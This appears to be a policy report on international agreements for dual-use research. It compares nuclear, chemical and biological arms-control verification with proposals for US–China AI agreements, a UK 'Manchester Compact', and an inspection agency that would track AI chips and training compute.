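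A company could reduce the problem by showing the same evidence to two or three evaluators who report separately. It could also agree in advance to publish the redacted material after a fixed period. Rivals often catch up within months, so much of the material would lose its commercial value but still be useful for checking whether the evaluators had been right. Anthropic has begun to involve several evaluators. It says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it has not said that they will all see the same evidence.

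An evaluator can also serve several governments. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This work spreads expertise, but it doesn't entitle METR to pass on a company's secrets.

### The United States and China

Few agreements on AI research would work without the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. Both governments signed the Bletchley declaration, and in 2024 each backed a UN resolution on AI proposed by the other. In May of that year their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. The Americans raised misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

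In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to promise than a limit on AI research would be. Neither side wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so each had reason to comply whatever the other did, but a government that slowed its AI companies would worry about falling behind.

Both governments have since competed to shape the rules. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The same week, the Trump administration published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

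Scientists from the two countries have found it easier to be specific. Meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines. One was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In April 2026 scientists issued a statement in London on AI and biology. Such statements bind no government, but they give negotiators wording that experts on both sides have already accepted. The red line on self-improvement is hard to apply, however. Anthropic's researchers still approve and direct the work, so the company would not have crossed it, even if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace.

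### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
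- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it.

The proposal followed a letter to Burnham in which the leaders of the AI Security Institute warned that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on more capable systems. The first guardrail is therefore more of a research goal than a rule that a company could follow today.

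Reporting incidents and giving independent experts access are more practical. Governments could agree on a deadline for reports and on what evaluators may see and publish. The announcement included none of these details and no penalty, but it committed the institute to publishing proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The third guardrail will add little to what METR already has if companies can still choose the evaluators, end an inquiry early or remove the evidence.

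The timetable is also slow for a danger that Burnham calls urgent. An agreement late in 2027 would come about a year after the proposal. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace stays the same, Anthropic's models would make about as much progress in that year as they used to make in two.

### Who should agree first

Supporters of a broad agreement argue that AI affects people everywhere, including those whose governments have no say over the companies. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, call for an inclusive dialogue in which the United Nations has an essential role. Another, more practical argument is that anyone can run an open-weight model anywhere, so a country outside the agreement could become a base for misuse. But broad talks tend to produce weak texts because reluctant governments have to accept them. So far, all the broad forums have produced reports and declarations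 without obligations.

A small coalition could go further, because few companies can train a frontier model and a deal among their home governments might cover most of the leading research. In early 1939, a pact between two laboratories would have done the same for research on fission neutrons. Members could also share confidential evidence more safely with five governments than with 193. But the choice of members matters more than the number. A coalition of American allies would leave out strong Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and might persuade China that the purpose was to hold it back. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore concludes that Britain's plan needs both the United States and China.

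One reason to act nationally first is that only governments with legal power over a company can make it report anything. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so it covers some of the research that European law may miss. Fortune (2026) reported in July that members of the US Congress from both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. National laws also give negotiators tested rules to copy. The usual objection, that a country acting alone will drive research abroad or hand the lead to a rival, is serious for a halt to research but much less so for a duty to report incidents, which costs a company little.

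In Britain, by contrast, Burnham's government wants international agreement before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that the government was considering the full range of options. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the question of making safety tests and incident reports mandatory in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could apply a reporting law to at least one frontier developer without waiting for the G20. It could then ask other governments to match a rule it had already imposed on its own leading company.

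## Treaties and inspection

A reporting law binds only the companies that a government can reach. To limit what other governments do, a government needs a treaty, and each side will want to verify, through inspection, measurement or other evidence, that the others are keeping their commitments. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, count artillery shells and take samples from a laboratory's walls, but they cannot measure what people know. They can therefore police dual-use research only where using the knowledge requires something physical, and this is easiest when that thing is rare and has few innocent uses.

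### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. The American proposal to the commission began as a report by a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The panel doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants under national control, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that operated such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

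The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls later. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

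The order of disarmament and inspection mattered so much because a country can't hand over its know-how. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and admit foreign inspectors at the start, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time and its experience permanently. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have refused any version. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

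### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, accepted that five countries already had nuclear weapons and required them to pursue disarmament in good faith. Every other member promised never to acquire the weapons and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had opened in 1957. In return, these countries kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every state joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it.

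The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the books of each plant over a set period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for at a plant should be zero, give or take measurement error. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved it between visits. They aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so at large plants the agency has to rely heavily on cameras and frequent checks.

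In 1992 IAEA safeguards exposed a false declaration by North Korea. The country said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times. Inspectors had missed a much larger programme in Iraq, where scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at the same complex where inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for traces of undeclared work, but countries don't have to sign it.

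Inspectors also need continued access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. By late 2025 the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

Technical knowledge spread throughout this period. The US government published a general account of the bomb project in August 1945, and the Soviet Union soon issued a translation. In an American experiment that began in 1964, a few young physicists using only published sources produced a credible bomb design within about three years. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took home designs for enrichment equipment, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

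President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Safeguards account for only part of the difference, because alliances, cost and political pressure also held countries back. But many more than nine countries have the necessary scientists, which suggests that controlling a scarce material can slow the spread of a weapon long after the knowledge of how to build it has become widespread.

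### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons for every member. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched them destroy all of it. The United States finished destroying the last declared stock in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The OPCW also inspects commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, which shows that inspectors can work in an industry with trade secrets.

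Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the OPCW's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever made such a demand, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and invite retaliation. Members can at least outvote a minority, as they did in June 2018 when they gave the OPCW the task of identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, over Russia's objection.

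The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Treaty members exchange yearly forms about their laboratories and biodefence work. CBW Events counted a record 117 forms for 2025 by early December. Its analyst Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, said a proposed cost of $600,000 was about 30% of the treaty's annual budget, which implies a budget of around $2 million.

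The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and then secretly broke it. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, became part of the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign inspectors had no right to visit. A defector described the wider programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted Russia's responsibility for the leak in 1992.

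Inspectors might not have uncovered the programme on their own. When British and American experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991, their hosts had already removed much of the evidence. The visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but the defector had told them where to look.

UN inspectors did better in Iraq after the Gulf War. They traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and found that it had bought tens of tonnes more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. This was a form of material accounting, but the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and few governments would accept such powers voluntarily.

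| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Inspectorate | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Declared weapons and listed chemicals | Nothing |
| A major failure | Iraq before 1991 | Syria after 2013 | The Soviet programme |

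### Why the protocol talks ended in 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise text. The United States rejected it on 25 July that year, and the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

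Mahley mainly argued that the chemical model does not suit biology. Only a limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so inspectors can visit all of them, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But a government could divert almost any sizeable biological facility to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable results.

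He also thought the protocol would hurt honest countries. Inspectors might learn trade secrets from a factory's layout, or expose weaknesses in defences against germ weapons. A rival could make a false accusation that was expensive to disprove. Some delegations also wanted protocol members to abolish separate export control groups, such as the Australia Group.

A badly handled visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had made the American drug industry warier of inspectors, and the Pentagon and CIA had secret biodefence research to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that one such project had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and made harmless bacteria there, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The project supported Mahley's point that small plants are hard to find, but undeclared work of this kind also makes other governments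 suspicious.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) report in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just backed Tóth's text. They argue that several American concerns had no basis in that text. They also see the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence", along with export controls, protective measures and the threat of a strong response, so it didn't have to catch every cheat to be worthwhile. Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003) reports that US government auditors later agreed with critics of the US rejection that the protocol would not have weakened export controls.

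Mahley was right that inspectors cannot list and account for every site that could make a biological weapon. This is a good reason not to copy nuclear safeguards, but a weaker reason not to investigate a particular site or a suspicious outbreak, as inspectors could have tried to do at Sverdlovsk.

NTI recounts that some delegations wanted to go on without the United States, but Tóth thought this made no sense given the size of the American biotechnology industry. At a review conference that autumn the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year to save it from outright failure. The talks might have failed anyway, because some other governments insisted on terms that the United States and its allies could not accept.

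### The working group, 2022–2026

In December 2022, the Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to consider seven topics, including national laws, transparency and verification. The group has 60 days of meetings over four years and must report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Its members are also designing two new bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms.

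One mechanism would provide scientific advice. Under the draft, a Review Group would report to governments every year, and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do more focused work. Temporary groups could examine urgent subjects, normally at 60 days' notice. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the OPCW's scientific board as a possible model. The board's 25 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Speakers at a UNIDIR meeting thought that a report could be more useful if it recorded disagreements instead of hiding them.

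The other mechanism would organise cooperation and assistance by matching countries that need laboratories, training or disease surveillance with those that can help. All members would sit on an advisory group, a small steering group would oversee the work, and a dedicated fund would pay for it.

Neither mechanism would involve inspections, and the draft would only set up another working group on verification. According to CBW Events, participants pointed out in December 2025 that a new organisation could be a decade or more away even if governments began negotiating a legal agreement immediately.

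Governments do not agree on what verification should cover. The United States wants to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them, while some other members want to cover the whole treaty, including its promises of assistance. They also dispute whether every measure must be legally binding, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts. China called for a binding protocol in November 2025. In September 2025, President Trump had proposed an AI verification system "that everyone can trust" to the UN General Assembly, but Guthrie doubts that governments would trust a system whose reasoning they could not see.

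Some researchers are working on the problems that Mahley raised. UNIDIR reports that VERTIC, a British verification group, and King's College London borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards. They mapped the steps of a hypothetical weapons programme, listed the signs each step might leave, and found that the treaty's existing yearly forms would miss some of those signs. A project in Hamburg is testing whether AI could detect a factory's switch to a different bacterial strain without revealing confidential details of the factory's process. These studies are early, but their methods rely on signs of particular activities rather than on a complete list of laboratories.

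### How much the members have agreed

Delegations had provisionally agreed on about half of the working group's draft in December 2025, 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% by the end of August. These figures make the group look closer to success than it is, because the remaining text contains the hardest disputes. Any government can also withdraw its consent until members adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

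CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Its daily reports show that the United States was also isolated on some points.

- **Iran** insisted that the group treat all parts of its mandate equally. In December 2025 it repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation supported.
- **Russia** objected to the way observers take part in the convention's annual meetings, which have therefore been purely procedural since 2022. In August 2026 it also pressed the group to consider its proposal for countries to report on their military laboratories abroad.
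- **The United States** was alone in August in opposing money from outside the membership, such as EU funds, for the assistance mechanism. It also stood alone against a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts.

The dispute over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines shows how hard it has become to agree even on voluntary advice. The guidelines are a short set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, which Tianjin University in China developed with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an international network of scientific academies. In 2022 the United States wanted members to endorse them. In December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

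By August 2026 the draft only "acknowledged" the guidelines. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran wanted members to "take note" of the guidelines instead. China replied that it had already given up the word "endorse" and would go no further, while Russia opposed the American position. Scientists can follow the guidelines whatever the diplomats decide, so the practical loss is small. But if governments cannot agree on principles that Chinese and American institutions wrote together, they will find it much harder to agree on binding inspections.

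The working group decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's nearly 190 members can block the group's report. In December 2025 the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, began rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported, telling delegates that "consensus here is not a veto". This saved time, but a government could still block the final text. The consensus rule has a purpose, since a verification system that the United States, Russia or China had voted against would have little value. This reasoning applies less to a panel of scientific advisers, which could be useful even if a few governments ignored it.

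The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* in Hürriyet Daily News. No outcome was public by the end of that day. If members adopt the report, the 2027 review conference must still approve it.

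CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether to move part of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That might help investigate attacks, but it would do less about secret development.

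### The promise to share biology

Much of the disagreement comes from the Biological Weapons Convention. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so they need some control over exports. Article X gives them the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The same fermenter, virus sample or dataset can fall under both articles.

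Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention promises cooperation on the peaceful uses of biology, which gave countries with no interest in germ weapons a reason to join. *BWC Article X* (2025) traces the promise to a Soviet-bloc draft of 1971, which largely followed the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-aligned countries, most of them poor or middle-income, strengthened the promise. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela now argue that sanctions and export controls, particularly American ones, break it by keeping out medical supplies and technology. The governments they accuse reply that they provide plenty of assistance and do not block legitimate trade.

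Neither side can prove its case, because the treaty does not define how much exchange is enough. The underlying dispute is over who judges a refusal to supply. Supplier countries want to decide for themselves, partly because their reasons may rest on secret intelligence, while some buyers want a way to challenge the decision. In August 2026 delegates agreed on part of a paragraph about transfer restrictions, but only by repeating statements from earlier conferences.

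Cooperation can itself arouse suspicion. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of hosting American-backed weapons work in public health laboratories. Ukraine and the United States replied that the partnership was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years. Such accusations may discourage governments from working together, and there is no trusted inspectorate to examine them.

This conflict would affect any worldwide limit on dual-use research. Refusing pathogen data to an Iranian or Cuban scientist could prevent misuse, breach Article X, or both. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective definitions and a right of appeal, which would make refusals easier to defend. These safeguards would not satisfy a government that regards all such controls as discrimination, but they might win over the many countries that mainly want vaccines and laboratories.

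### An inspection agency for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the most powerful AI projects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. To work, such an agency would need something in AI that its inspectors could count, as IAEA inspectors count uranium.

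Advanced chips are the best candidate for inspection. Most leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This supply chain is narrower than the one for uranium, which many countries mine, though China is building its own chip supply chain. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space.

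| Nuclear safeguards | Possible equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Most of them do harmless work |
| Enrichment plant | Large data centre | Developers can split work between smaller sites |
| Significant quantity | Limit on computing power used in training | Better methods need less power |
| Bomb | Weights of a dangerous model | Anyone who has a copy can make more |

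In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a system for inspecting AI training. Authorities would track who owned the chips. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full account of the training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the account.

The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. Suppose a company used 5% of the chips in a declared data centre for a forbidden project. If inspectors checked 60 chips at random, they would find at least one used for the project with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But this calculation holds only if nobody has tampered with the records, and a government that controls the chips has plenty of opportunity to do so. It also doesn't cover data centres that inspectors don't know exist, which was the problem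 in Iraq.

AI is more like biology than nuclear weapons in that its tools have many civilian uses. Highly enriched uranium has few, so an undeclared stock is alarming, but the same chips can run a search engine or train a model for cyberattacks. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing, and companies would fear that inspections would expose their secrets, as drug companies did in 2001. Recording fingerprints of the models instead of the models themselves would reduce that risk. The OPCW's visits to commercial plants also show that an industry can tolerate inspections.

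The threshold is harder to set than the one for plutonium, because developers need less computing power each year to train an equally capable model. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a project that required 10,000 chips today would need only about 370 in three years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. An agency could lower its threshold regularly, much as members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits without a new treaty, but it would then have to inspect more and more sites.

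An agency could do least about models whose weights someone has already released or stolen, because inspectors could not account for the copies. It would therefore be more useful for checking a limit on large new training projects than for preventing the misuse of released models. It could give a company or government the evidence it would need before agreeing to pause alongside its rivals.

The sharing side of the nuclear bargain would also be hard to copy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian reactors in return for giving up bombs, and inspectors could watch the reactors. With AI, the useful product and the dangerous one may be the same model. Countries that gave up building frontier models might accept guaranteed, safeguarded use of other countries' models, but the American order that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 will have made such a guarantee harder to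 believe.

Governments would also have to decide who stops first, as they did in 1946. If every company stopped training larger models tomorrow, American developers would keep the strongest models and the know-how behind them. China might see this freeze as leaving it permanently behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. If China were allowed to catch up first, the United States would object. Governments could start with inspections alone, so that each side could count the other's chips before either gave anything up.

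President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in July 1957. An AI agency proposed now and set up at the same pace would open in mid-2030.
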